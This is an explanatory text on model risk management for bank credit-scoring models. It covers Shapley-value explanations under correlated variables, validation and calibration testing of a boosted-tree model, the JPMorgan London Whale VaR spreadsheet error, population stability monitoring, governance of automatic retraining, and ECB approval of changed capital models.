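The answer depends on how the bank calculates v(S), the average estimate when only some facts are known. In the interventional version, the program fills in the unknown variables with values from the reference group, regardless of the known values. The model doesn't use the data feed's figure, so revealing it doesn't change v(S). The bureau's figure therefore gets 0.8 and the data feed's gets zero.

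In the conditional version, the program averages only over people who share the applicant's known values. Anyone who matches the applicant's figure in the data feed also matches the applicant's figure at the bureau, so revealing the first of the two figures moves the estimate by the full 0.8, and revealing the second adds nothing. Each figure comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets 0.4.

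| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Card use, credit bureau | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Card use, data feed | 0 | 0.4 |
| Time in job | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First reason on the notice | Card use | Time in job |

Both columns are correct by their own definitions, but the main reason the applicant receives depends on which definition the bank's software uses.

The interventional version seems the better fit for the notice, because reasons must relate only to factors actually scored, and the data feed was not one of them. The conditional version is more useful to a validator who wants to know whether a model's estimates correlate with a variable it does not use. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026) gives the example of the Apple Card in 2019, where women appeared to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles. Gender was not an input, so its interventional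 Shapley value would have been zero.

The interventional version is also flawed, because it fills in unknown values by creating applicants who could not exist, such as someone with a $30,000 loan and monthly repayments of $40. The model was not trained on such cases, so its estimates for them are close to arbitrary, but they are still included in the average.

The problem gets worse if the trees use both copies. Whether a given tree splits on the bureau's figure or the data feed's doesn't affect accuracy, so the choice is arbitrary. The bank could retrain the model, get the same estimate for every applicant, and find that most of the importance assigned to one copy had moved to the other. Exact copies are rare and easy to remove, but near-copies are common among 150 variables from a credit file.

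### Testing the tools against a known answer

Cickovic and Serafino, who work on model review at the Bank of England, tested how much correlation matters in practice. The PRA, which is part of the Bank, previewed their work at its October 2025 roundtables and expected it to be published in January 2026. The study came out on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, on 11 June.

Cickovic and Serafino simulated data so that they would know each variable's true weight. Each dataset had 50,000 rows and 50 variables, and the outcome was a weighted sum of the variables plus noise. The variables were independent in one type of dataset and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, as is typical of credit data. The researchers fitted a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, and ranked the variables with SHAP, LIME, partial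 dependence and permutation importance. They then compared each ranking with the true weights, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

Every tool came close to 1 when the variables were independent, but when they were correlated the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs were below zero. In many runs, a variable from the true top three dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. The PRA told firms that using such tools is "likely to mislead" about the importance of variables and the behaviour of the model.

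In the PRA's slides on boosted trees, all four tools ranked the variable that was truly 35th either second or third. The variable that was truly third was missing from all four top tens.

But this may reflect the trees more than the tools. The "truth" in the study is the set of weights that generated the data, and a model trained on correlated variables can predict well while relying on different variables. If the trees used the 35th variable as a stand-in for more important ones, a tool that ranks it second is describing the model correctly. Two results in the slides support this explanation. The four tools work quite differently, yet their results for the trees largely agreed. The tools also did better on the linear regression, where eight or nine of their top ten variables were in the true top ten, compared with five or six for the trees.

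The regulation requires a notice to a declined applicant to name the factors that the lender scored, so it should name the 35th variable if the trees relied on it. But a ranking of those factors will mislead a validator who reads it as a list of what causes default, or a loan officer who uses it to advise customers. The study doesn't separate errors about what the model relied on from errors about what causes default. It also compares variables that are independent of each other with only one mixture of many weak and a few strong correlations, so it can't show whether the weak correlations alone would do much harm.

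### What a bank can do about it

Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated variables and explaining the groups. In the example with two copies of card use, this removes the disagreement, since the pair gets 0.8 in both versions. Grouping also prevents a common mistake in writing notices. If the model had three measures of card use that contributed about 0.18 each, ranking them separately would move card use from the applicant's main reason to the fourth.

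Choosing the groups is the hard part. Cickovic and Serafino's examples include "credit behaviour" and "socioeconomic status", which might suit a validation report but are too vague for a notice that must give specific reasons. Narrower groups, such as card use or missed payments, can go on a notice but remain correlated with each other. The researchers concede that defining meaningful groups can be a research project in itself when many variables are correlated. They are also sceptical of more refined Shapley methods, because conditional SHAP requires an estimate of how all the variables vary together, causal SHAP requires a map of what causes what, and both are slow and fragile with many variables.

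They would rather see firms test how a model's output responds to structured changes in its inputs. The lending bank could do this with its notices. It would take 1,000 declined applicants, replace the values behind each person's four stated reasons with typical ones, and run the model again. For the applicant at 18%, the contributions in the first column suggest that the estimate would fall to about 5%, well below the line. If the bank found that most of the 1,000 stayed above 8%, it would have good grounds to doubt its reasons. (The altered applicants may be unrealistic too, so this is a check rather than proof.)

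A related tool, the counterfactual explanation, gives the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this may suit ordinary customers better than technical explanations, and give the example of a mortgage the lender would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. A US lender could add such a sentence to its notice, but could not safely substitute it for the reasons for the denial. An applicant who narrowly missed the cutoff might have got the loan by asking for $500 less, even if the size of the loan had little effect on their score.

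The bank can also avoid these tools by choosing a model that people can read directly, such as a small additive model. Each variable's contribution then comes directly from its curve, so the reasons match the model exactly once the bank has picked a reference group. When two variables are nearly identical, though, chance may still decide which one gets the weight during training. The linear regression's good results on the PRA's slides also overstate its merits a little, because the simulated outcome was linear.

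Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to adapt their rules. They point out that under the current rules, a model that is hard to explain gets a higher risk rating, which in turn brings stricter demands for explanation. They propose that firms set a standard of explainability for each use and combine several explanation tools, because no single one is enough. Supervisors could then waive the standard for a complex model that falls only slightly short of it and performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the firm would test the model's stability often, monitor its output, keep people involved, and have an automatic way to stop it. For capital calculations, supervisors might allow such models only for some types of loan, or set a higher minimum for the resulting capital requirement.

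The lending bank's gain of 0.018 over the refitted regression might or might not count as "significantly better". Even if it did, a waiver would help only with validators and supervisors. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no exemption for accurate models, so the bank would still have to give the correct reasons to each of the 40,000 applicants it declines every quarter.

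## Validating the model before use

The data scientists have spent months on the boosted trees and want them to pass. The head of personal loans expects them to earn about $1.6 million a year more than a refitted regression. Validation is the bank's last chance to find a serious fault before the model is used to decide applications. Because the model is in Tier 2, the bank's own schedule requires a full validation before use, and the head of model risk makes the final decision.

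### Who is independent enough

SR 26-2 replaced the general rule that validators should be separate from developers and users with a focus on rigour. This mainly changes where validators can sit in the organisation, because the Federal Reserve, in its 2011 cover letter, already judged validation by the quality of the criticism and by what the bank did about the problems raised.

The lending bank could therefore ask data scientists from its car-loan team to validate the trees. They probably know more about boosting than a central department that has spent ten years on scorecards, and a validator who can't follow the code is no use, even if independent. The two teams might trade favours, though. If the personal-loan team will be reviewing the car-loan model in June, the car-loan team won't want to be harsh when it does its own review in March. To reduce this risk, the bank can have the reviewers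 report to the head of model risk during the validation, and have that person assess their work instead of the head of lending.

There is a reasonable case for the older rule. An examiner can check an organisation chart quickly, but judging rigour requires reading the validation report and knowing enough to see what is missing. It is also easier for a bank that wants to save money to call a thin review rigorous than to falsely claim that it has a separate department.

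### Taking the model over and running it again

The validators first check that they have the plan, the table of 150 variables, the log of 200 variants, the code, the trained model and the test results. If they accept an unfinished model, they will end up helping to finish it and will then have to judge their own choices.

Validators start with the design. For each main choice, they ask what else the data scientists could have done and whether it would have changed many decisions. The definition of default is a good choice to check. The bank counts only defaults within 12 months, so a borrower who stops paying in month 14 counts as good in the training data. The comparison sample includes about 20,000 loans from 2022, and the bank already knows how they performed in their second year. If the trees are much worse at ranking second-year defaults than first-year ones, the bank may be approving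 people who simply default later. Validators also check whether risk moves in a sensible direction as each variable changes, although explanation tools can mislead them when variables are correlated.

Next the validators rerun the developers' code with the same data and random seed, which should give the same AUC to the last digit. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete. Rerunning the code repeats any mistakes in it, so the validators also write their own program to pull the loans from the bank's systems. Suppose their program finds 900 loans that the data scientists marked as repaid, although the bank had sold them to a debt collector before they were 90 days overdue. The validators correct the 900, retrain the trees and find that the AUC hardly changes, so the error is minor.

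The validators then build their own challenger model. The data scientists already built one, the refitted regression that scored 0.752, but they had little reason to make it good. Suppose a validator spends two weeks on a regression with 30 variables, a few curves and some combinations of variables, uses the comparison sample to settle its design, and scores it once on the sealed sample. If it scores 0.760, the trees' advantage falls from 0.018 to 0.010. On the earlier cost figures, and assuming the new regression costs no more to run than the old one, the trees are worth about $0.4 million a year more than the simpler model. The smaller advantage doesn't make the trees unsafe, and it isn't the validators' job to maximise profit, but the head of personal loans should see the figure before deciding to take on a model this hard to explain.

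### Testing the probabilities

A good AUC doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are right, so the validators also run a calibration test. They sort the sealed loans into bands by predicted probability and compare predicted with actual defaults. One band has 5,000 loans with a predicted default probability of 4%, so they expect 200 defaults. If each loan defaults or not independently of the rest, the standard deviation of that count is:

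√(n·p·(1 − p)) = √(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 13.9

The band had 236 defaults, which is 36 too many, or 2.6 standard deviations. With independent defaults and a correct 4%, a count that high would come up only about 0.6% of the time. (If the validators test ten bands, the chance that at least one looks this bad by luck is about 6%, so they shouldn't treat the worst of the ten as if they had picked it in advance.)

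On this evidence, most people would conclude that the model underestimates risk. However, defaults are not independent. Borrowers share an economy, and when a large employer closes or interest rates rise, many of them get into trouble together. If any two loans in the band have a default correlation of ρ, the standard deviation becomes:

√(n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ])

Because ρ is multiplied by 4,999, even a tiny correlation makes a large difference.

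| Default correlation, ρ | Standard deviation | 236 defaults is this many standard deviations high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.0001 | 17.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 33.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.005 | 70.6 | 0.5 |

If the band's true default rate averages 4% and typically differs from that average by about 0.6 percentage points in a given year, the correlation is only 0.001. In a year when the true rate is 4.6%, the bank would expect 230 defaults, and 236 would be unremarkable.

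More loans wouldn't solve this. With 500,000 loans in the band, the independent part of the variation would almost vanish, but the result for the whole band would still depend on whether the year was good or bad. The validators would need data from more years, but the sealed sample covers borrowers from a single quarter.

If defaults exceed predictions in the band with predicted default rates near 4%, validators can check the other bands, which went through the same year. If defaults ran about 18% above prediction in every band, the model probably ranks borrowers correctly but predicts too few defaults overall. The bank could correct this by adding about 0.17 to every borrower's log-odds of default, but if the year was simply a bad one, the corrected model will predict too many defaults afterwards. If the other bands defaulted as predicted, the economy is an unlikely explanation, and the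 validators should look for a cause specific to borrowers near 4%.

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. The bank uses these estimates to decline applicants above 8%, not to set interest rates. If the model is too low by the same amount on the log-odds scale, an applicant it puts at 8% has an actual probability of about 9.4%.

### Weak segments, bad inputs and the production code

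The data scientists reported results for groups they chose, such as people with short credit histories. Validators can also search for groups that nobody thought to check, for example by fitting a small decision tree to the model's errors on the comparison sample to identify the kinds of applicant the model gets most wrong. Some groups will look bad by chance, so the validators check the worst one on the sealed sample.

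Suppose the group is people who have been self-employed for less than two years. The sealed sample has 2,000 of them, and the model predicted that 5%, or 100, would default, but 160 did. The excess is 6.2 standard deviations if defaults are independent and still about 3.6 if their correlation is 0.001. Unlike the result for the 4% band, this one remains significant after the correction, so the validators can be fairly confident that the model underestimates the default rate for this group.

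Next, the validators can stress the inputs by cutting everyone's income by 10% and raising their card use by 20 percentage points, roughly as a recession might, and see whether the estimates rise by a believable amount. They can't test whether the estimates would be right in a recession, because the bank's data don't include one.

Validators should also test what happens when the credit bureau's feed fails and every bureau variable arrives blank. A regression usually produces an error, but common programs for boosted trees send missing values down a preset branch and return a score that looks normal. If the trees then approved 71% of applicants instead of 60%, the bank would make about 120 extra loans a day until somebody noticed.

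Finally, the validators test the software that will run the model in production, which is often a different program from the one the data scientists used. They put 10,000 past applications through both and compare the scores. Suppose 9,962 match and 38 don't, and all 38 applicants left their income blank, which a programmer coded as zero. That error would affect about 380 applicants a quarter, too few to noticeably change the AUC, but any of them might be wrongly declined.

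### Grading the findings and deciding

The US agencies provide no scale for grading findings. The lending bank uses three grades of its own. A critical finding stops the launch, a major one restricts the model's use until the bank has fixed it, and a minor one can wait for the next version.

| Finding | Grade | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Production software turns missing incomes into zero | Critical | Correct it and repeat the comparison of 10,000 applications |
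| Model keeps scoring when bureau data are blank | Critical | Make the system stop and pass applications to staff |
| Defaults among the newly self-employed 60% above prediction | Major | Send these applicants to a loan officer until a retrained model passes |
| Probabilities possibly too low overall | Minor for ranking | Keep the ban on setting interest rates; look again with another year's outcomes |
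| Sold loans marked as repaid | Minor | Correct them at the next retraining |
| Validator's regression reaches 0.760 | None | Owner reconsiders the case for the trees and records the reasons |

Once the bank has fixed the two critical faults, the head of model risk could reasonably approve the trees with limits. The 2011 cover letter lists the usual kinds of limit: adjusting the output, restricting the use, and relying on other models as well. It also says senior managers should know a model's limitations when they use it for decisions.

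Rejection makes more sense when the design is flawed. If the validators found that much of the trees' gain came from a variable the bank learns only after lending, limiting the model's use would not help. The data scientists would have to remove the variable, rebuild the model, and test it on new sealed loans.

Approval with limits is the natural compromise, but it is easy to abuse. The owner gets to use the model and promises to fix the remaining problems later, when other work may take priority. The bank can make the limits harder to forget by building them into the production system. For example, if the model is not approved for newly self-employed applicants, the software can refer them to a loan officer. The bank can also give the approval an expiry date.

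### Using a model before validation is complete

Validation normally comes before first use. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validating it, and give "an urgent business need" as their example. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, tell the people concerned about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The agencies don't define "urgent" or say how long the exception can last.

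If a credit bureau gave three weeks' notice that it would stop supplying a figure the old scorecard depends on, the bank would have to stop lending, lend without the figure, or start using the new tree-based model before the validators had finished. That seems urgent, while wanting the new model in place for a spring marketing campaign does not.

The bank could allow the trees to approve at most 5,000 loans over 90 days, with a weekly check on the approval rate. The cap lets the bank calculate how much it is risking. If the default rate was 8% instead of the expected 4%, 200 more loans would default, and the bank would lose about $1.2 million at $6,000 each. Closer monitoring alone would protect the bank much less, because few loans default in their first 90 days, even if the model is poor. The bank should also finish the quick tests before lending begins. Comparing 10,000 scores takes a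 day or two and would have caught the missing incomes.

Even during such an exception, the bank still owes declined applicants accurate reasons.

### Validating a model the bank has bought

A vendor offering a credit model to a bank may refuse to share the code or training data because competitors could copy them. The Federal Reserve and OCC acknowledge that banks often get less information from vendors than from their own developers. They still consider validation important and say that the bank should understand the model's concept, design, development data and performance, but they don't say how much understanding is enough when the vendor withholds some of this information. The bank's own staff or an outside party can do the validation.

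Without the code, the validators can't rerun the development, so they have to test how the model behaves. They can send the vendor past applications with the outcomes removed, then compare the returned scores with what happened. They can change one input at a time and see whether the score moves sensibly. They can still use their own regression as a challenger and search for weak segments as they did with the trees.

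A test on the bank's sealed loans can overstate how well a vendor's model performs if the vendor trained it on credit files that already record how those borrowers repaid. The model might score 0.78 on the sealed loans but 0.75 on borrowers whose outcomes could not have been in its training data. The bank therefore has to know when the vendor's data end and test the model on loans whose outcomes came later.

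The contract is the best place to get that date, and the bank has the most bargaining power before it signs. It should also ask for:

- a list of the inputs, and a description of the people in the training data
- the right to run test cases in bulk, including invented ones
- specific reasons for each low score, in a form the bank can check
- notice before the vendor changes the model, and access to the old version while the bank tests the new one
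- an independent validator's access to the code, under a confidentiality agreement

A small lender may not get all of this from a large vendor, but it can detect unannounced changes without the vendor's help by submitting the same 1,000 test cases every month. If the scores differ from one month to the next, somebody has changed the model.

Tests of a model's behaviour won't reliably reveal a variable that stands in for race, or a weakness among applicants the bank has never lent to. When banks customise models they have bought, the agencies expect them to document, justify and evaluate the changes as part of validation. If a vendor won't disclose the inputs or allow bulk testing, the bank can't meet its own standards for a Tier 2 model and should buy something else.

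### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's own money, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. The press called these the "London Whale" trades. One problem was a new model of value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in 20. Banks set limits on VaR, so a model that lowers the figure lets traders take more risk without exceeding the limit.

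According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank's first detailed account, the office developed the model between August and November 2011 to prepare for new international capital rules. The bank's independent Model Review Group examined it from November to January and approved it in late January. Around the same time, VaR exceeded its limits. While the group was still reviewing the model, senior managers temporarily raised the bank-wide limit because they expected the new model to produce a lower figure.

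The modeller reported to a trader, who sent an email on 23 January telling the modeller to "keep the pressure" on the reviewers, according to the bank's final report, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. *The Importance of Excel* (2013) recounts from the same report that the reviewers noticed this but approved the model anyway, while saying that the office should automate it and fix another significant flaw.

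After the losses, the group found that nobody had automated the model, and that it contained several other errors. The worst was in the calculation of how much a rate had changed. The modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

| | Intended | In the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Rate rises from 100 to 110 | 10 / 105 = 9.5% | 10 / 210 = 4.8% |

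Dividing by the sum of two numbers instead of their average made every change come out half as large as it should have been. JPMorgan's report says the error probably halved the estimated volatility and so lowered VaR. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) repeats that finding and adds that the new model cut the office's VaR by about half, which ended the breach of the limit and left room for riskier trading. The error doesn't explain the whole drop, because JPMorgan expected even a correct version of the model to give a lower figure.

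Rebuilding the calculation would have caught the mistake, as would entering 100 and 110 and checking the answer by hand. Instead, the reviewers concentrated on the methodology, where the intended formula was correct, and on test results that the office had supplied. They also relied on the office to run the old and new models side by side. A reviewer who had run that comparison independently would have wanted to know how much of the drop came from better modelling.

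Comparing the model with actual losses would also have worked, but more slowly. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and the VaR figure is half what it should be, losses exceed it on about one day in five instead of one in 20. Over a month of 21 trading days, that means about four such losses instead of one. The portfolio roughly tripled in size between the end of December and the end of March, so a month was a long time to wait.

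A correct VaR may not have prevented the loss. The portfolio had no risk limits of its own, the office's risk managers did not challenge the traders forcefully, and senior managers had just shown that they would raise a limit when the office broke it. The task force lists the model as one of five failings. I would claim only that a higher VaR would have made the growing position harder to defend.

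 For the same reason, the case is weak evidence that validation prevents losses.

This case is better evidence about how a bank can bypass validation while appearing to do it. The Model Review Group was independent on paper, as the guidance of April 2011 recommended, and it saw that the spreadsheets were a problem, but it accepted a promise to fix them instead of requiring the repair. This supports the agencies' later view that formal independence doesn't guarantee a rigorous review, although it doesn't show that banks can do without the separation. The errors were also quick to find once somebody looked. A senior risk team moved in on 27 April, and by early May the bank had found them and gone back to the old model. Still, this is one case, and it is famous because it went wrong, whereas a bad model that validators stop before launch doesn't lead to a Senate report.

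In January 2013, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued consent orders over the losses. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) reported that the board's review committee had recommended more systematic reports to directors on model approval. The task force had already changed the Model Review Group's job so that the group would analyse results independently, check the systems a model runs on, and sign off on the fixes a business had promised.

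## Monitoring, retraining and getting changes approved

Suppose the head of model risk approves the boosted trees with limits, and the bank starts using them in January. The bank can check them by recalculating their AUC, but it needs a year of repayments before it can count the defaults. It can't finish that check on the first quarter's loans until the end of March the following year, when it will have made 300,000 loans with the model. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) point out in *PDx* that the same delay affects training. Even a lender that uses its newest complete data builds its model on loans that are already a year old.

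Monitoring therefore relies heavily on indirect signs. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC describe it as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets may have changed. The lending bank's plan might look like this:

| What the bank watches | When it knows | Alert level | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with missing credit bureau data | Same day | Over 2% | Pass them to staff |
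| Share of applicants approved | Weekly | Below 57% or above 63% | Find the variable that moved |
| Stability index of the model's estimates | Monthly | 0.10, then 0.25 | Investigate; at 0.25, revalidate |
| Decisions that loan officers overturn | Quarterly | Over 5% | Read the files |
| Loans 30 days overdue after three months | Three months after lending | 20% above forecast | Look for the groups responsible |
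| Actual against predicted defaults | A year after lending | 20% above prediction | Consider recalibrating |
| AUC | A year after lending | Below 0.75 | Consider retraining |

These alert levels are invented, except for the two on the stability index, which are customary in the industry.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the mix of applicants has moved since the bank developed the model. The bank sorts applicants into bands and compares each band's actual share, a, with the share it expected from the development data, e:

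PSI = Σ (a − e)·ln(a / e)

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. If nothing has moved, the index is zero. Here is the calculation for three bands of estimated default probability:

| Estimated default probability | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 15% | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| 5% to 15% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
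| Below 5% | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.667) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.081 |

By convention, analysts ignore an index below 0.10, investigate one between 0.10 and 0.25, and treat anything higher as a serious shift. This bank's index is 0.081, so its monitoring report would raise no alert, even though the riskiest band has grown by half and now contains 10,000 more applicants a quarter.

The customary levels are rules of thumb that don't adjust for sample size. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an index of roughly (number of bands − 1) / (number of applicants). A small lender with ten bands and 100 applicants a month should expect about 0.09 from chance. The lending bank has 100,000 applicants a quarter, so chance explains almost none of its 0.081, which reflects a real change in who is applying.

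The comparison should always be with the development data. If the shares in the example had moved in four equal quarterly steps and the bank had compared each quarter with the previous one, it would have seen four readings of about 0.005.

### What the index misses

The formula doesn't use data on defaults, so it can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to default. Suppose a new kind of lender starts offering instalment loans and doesn't report them to the credit bureaus. The bank's applicants look the same in its data and get the same estimates, so the index stays at zero. But many of them now have debts that the bank can't see, so applicants with an estimated 4% chance of default actually default at a rate of 6%. Statisticians call this concept drift, as opposed to data drift, which is a change in the inputs.

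The index can also raise a false alarm. An advertising campaign aimed at recent graduates might push it to 0.30 even though the model ranks graduates accurately.

A bank that calculates the index for one variable at a time can also miss changes in how the variables combine. Suppose half of all applicants use their cards heavily and half are new in their jobs. In the development data, 20% of applicants were both. Now 40% are both, but each group is still half of all applicants, so both indices are zero. The boosted trees treat that combination as especially risky, so an index of their final estimates would probably rise. The Prudential Regulation Authority defines a model's operating boundaries as the range of the data used to estimate it, including how the variables move together, and says firms should assume that model risk increases outside them. The lending bank could count how many applicants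 fall outside that range each month.

The 30-day figure in the plan is important because only outcomes can reveal concept drift, but it is still a rough guide. People who miss a payment in the first three months include fraudsters and people who forgot to set up a direct debit, and they may have little in common with people who lose their jobs in month ten.

Two studies give some evidence of how fast models decline. Amed and colleagues tested four methods on peer-to-peer, business and car loans. Tree-based models were best at identifying defaulters but needed frequent updates, while logistic regression and neural networks lost more of their performance over time. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) reports a similar contrast on 590,540 transactions. When the test moved to a later period, the AUC of an LSTM, a neural network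 that processes sequences, fell from 0.9205 to 0.8579, while XGBoost's fell by only 0.0017. Both results are encouraging for the lending bank's choice of boosted trees, but fraud is a different problem from default, and neither study covers a bank like this one through a recession.

### Responding to a breach

The Federal Reserve and OCC say that banks generally consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model when its performance deviates meaningfully from expectations. The bank sets the thresholds for that deviation, and its own policy determines the response.

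*Model risk management principle for banks* (2022), a consultation draft from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), proposed that firms set a maximum tolerance for underperformance. If a model breached it, the firm would apply controls, such as an alternative model or more frequent monitoring, and then recalibrate or redevelop the model. It would also promptly inform owners, users, validators and senior managers. The PRA made the part on escalation less prescriptive in the final version. At its roundtables in October 2025, the PRA reported that firms often linked the frequency of monitoring to a model's tier but mostly had no numerical limits in their policies. This gap matters because an owner can describe almost any decline as normal if no limit was set in advance.

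The bank should first find out whether the customers have changed or only the data. If a credit bureau starts reporting balances in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the stability index will jump. Retraining on those figures would build the error into the model.

### Recalibration, retraining and redevelopment

If the breach is real, the bank has several possible repairs. The quickest is an overlay, which leaves the model alone and adjusts its output, for example by sending certain applicants to a loan officer. The others change the model:

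| | What changes | Effect on ranking | Check at the lending bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | How the model converts scores into probabilities | None | Validators repeat the calibration test |
| Retraining | The trees, which the program fits to newer loans with the same variables and settings | Some applicants change places | Out-of-time test, approval rates by group, sample of refusal reasons |
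| Redevelopment | The variables, the method or the definition of default | Possibly large | Full validation and a new approval |

Recalibration is the mildest of these changes but can still affect many people. Suppose the bank adds 0.17 to everyone's log-odds, the correction that came up during validation. Nobody's rank changes, but the bank declines anyone above 8%, so it would now decline people whose old estimate was between 6.8% and 8%. If one applicant in ten is in that range, the bank declines 10,000 more people a quarter. It could instead raise the cutoff to about 9.4% and approve the same people as before, now knowing that they are riskier than it had estimated. The owner should make this business decision openly rather than let it follow from a technical repair.

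SR 26-2 doesn't define a material change, so a US bank needs its own definition. I would not base it on labels alone. The PRA's term "dynamic recalibration", for example, can include models that refit themselves, which is retraining in the table above. A definition based on effects is harder to get around. The lending bank could treat a change as material if it is a redevelopment or if it alters more than 5% of decisions on last quarter's applications.

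### When a model retrains itself

Software can retrain a model automatically every month, but this fits poorly with how banks approve models. The head of model risk approves one particular version, such as a specific set of decision trees, so within months the validation report would describe a model that the bank no longer uses.

Amed and colleagues argue for frequent automatic updates. Lenders usually retrain only after a model has clearly declined, and by then they have lost money. Every month, their system tests new candidates against the current model, the champion, on loans from a later period, and the best one becomes the champion.

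If the bank replaces the champion whenever a challenger scores higher, a challenger that is exactly as good will win about half the time, and the bank would change models around six times a year for no benefit. Each change would give some applicants a different answer. Requiring the challenger to win by a set margin would prevent most of these changes. For example, if each AUC has a standard error of 0.005 and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0022. An equally good challenger would then win by 0.005 or more only about once in 80 comparisons.

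More generally, validators can approve the retraining procedure along with the model and agree limits for it in advance. For the lending bank, the software might install a new version without a fresh approval only if:

- it uses the same 150 variables and the same settings
- its AUC on the newest loans with known outcomes beats the champion's by at least 0.005
- it changes no more than 2% of decisions compared with the version it replaces
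- it changes no more than 5% of decisions compared with the last version that people validated
- no group's approval rate moves by more than one percentage point

If a version fails any of these tests, the old one stays in place until somebody has looked at the new one.

The 5% limit is meant to catch small changes that add up. If each monthly update changes 1% of a model's decisions, the model never breaches the 2% limit, but after a year up to 12% of its decisions could differ from those of the version that the validators tested. The bank therefore has to keep that version and score each month's applications with both it and the current one. According to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), the British principles require firms to assess the sum of such changes over a long enough period to see whether they need to intervene. The PRA told firms in 2025 that tracking cumulative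 minor changes is a practical way to stop a model drifting without oversight.

It also said that checks every six months may be too infrequent to show whether a self-updating model is performing as expected and staying within the firm's risk appetite. This seems right, since a six-monthly report on a model that retrains monthly covers six different models. But more frequent reports help only with things that change quickly. The lending bank can usefully check its inputs, estimates and approvals every week, but a weekly AUC would mostly repeat the previous week's figure.

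I doubt the lending bank needs automatic retraining. Its training data contain 720,000 loans, and each month adds about 20,000 with known outcomes, or less than 3%. Retraining once a year, with a person checking the result, would probably capture most of the benefit. Automatic retraining is easier to justify for fraud models, because fraudsters change their methods deliberately and the bank often learns within weeks which transactions were fraudulent.

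Automatic retraining can also hide slow drift if the software resets the expected shares in the stability index each time, because the index then starts again from zero.

### Fallback models

The PRA warned that a machine-learning model may deteriorate so abruptly that a firm has little time to repair it. It suggested that firms approve a fallback or challenger model in advance and, for extreme cases, have a kill switch. Deterioration can occur even after good testing, although the PRA called it a consequence of poor testing during development. No test on loans from early 2025 could have shown how an unreported kind of debt would affect defaults two years later.

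The refitted regression is the natural fallback for the lending bank. Using it instead of the trees leads to about 432 extra defaults a year, which at $6,000 each cost about $50,000 a week. If the trees have failed and the default rate among approved borrowers has risen from 3.7% to 5%, keeping the trees costs about $360,000 a week. Because switching costs so much less than keeping a failed model, the bank can reasonably switch before it is sure what has gone wrong.

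A fallback works only if the bank keeps its data feeds running, monitors it and makes sure it produces accurate reasons for refusals. It should also share as few dependencies with the main model as possible. If both need the same credit bureau feed, the fallback won't help when that feed fails. The bank would then have to use the kill switch and send about 1,100 applications a day to its loan officers, which for most banks would mean suspending much of their lending.

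### How the ECB approves changes to capital models

The lending bank can make all of these changes on its own authority. A euro-area bank needs permission for material changes to its capital models, and until September 2026 it had to wait for a full review first. Koranyi reported for Reuters that requests could lead to an on-site investigation and that banks might have to run the old and new models in parallel for long periods. The ECB carried out 74 such investigations in 2025, and more than 90% followed a bank's request for a first approval or a material change.

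The system slowed down model repairs as well as attempts to save capital. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026), the number of applications had strained supervisors and delayed banks that wanted to fix deficiencies in their models. It also left the ECB little time for investigations of its own choosing. In *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025), the ECB still planned to keep the investigations triggered by banks' requests, while gradually adding more on its own initiative.

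The ECB (2026) went further in its announcement of 30 March. Since 1 October 2026, a bank has been able to use a materially changed credit risk model shortly after submitting a complete application. One of the bank's internal control functions must first credibly confirm that the model complies with the rules and that the bank is ready to use it. A material change no longer automatically triggers an on-site investigation, but the ECB can still make the bank wait for one in "sensitive cases".

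If the new model lowers risk weights, the percentages that convert loans into the risk-weighted exposure on which capital depends, the bank gets little or none of the benefit at first. The ECB sets a floor at 98% of the current risk weights for a material change and 100% for a material extension, where a bank applies an approved model to additional loans. The ECB lifts the floor only after an on-site investigation.

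Suppose a bank has €4 billion of consumer loans with an average risk weight of 50%, and its new model would reduce that to 42.5%. Assume that the floor applies to the average and that the bank needs capital of 12% of its risk-weighted exposure:

| | Average risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | €240.0 million |
| New model with the floor | 49% | €235.2 million |
| New model without the floor | 42.5% | €204.0 million |

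The bank saves €4.8 million straight away but has to wait for the other €31.2 million. The example's 15% reduction is in the middle of the range that Alonso and Carbó estimated for XGBoost at a Spanish bank, so under the floor, a bank making a switch like that would not get most of the capital saving until investigators had seen the model.

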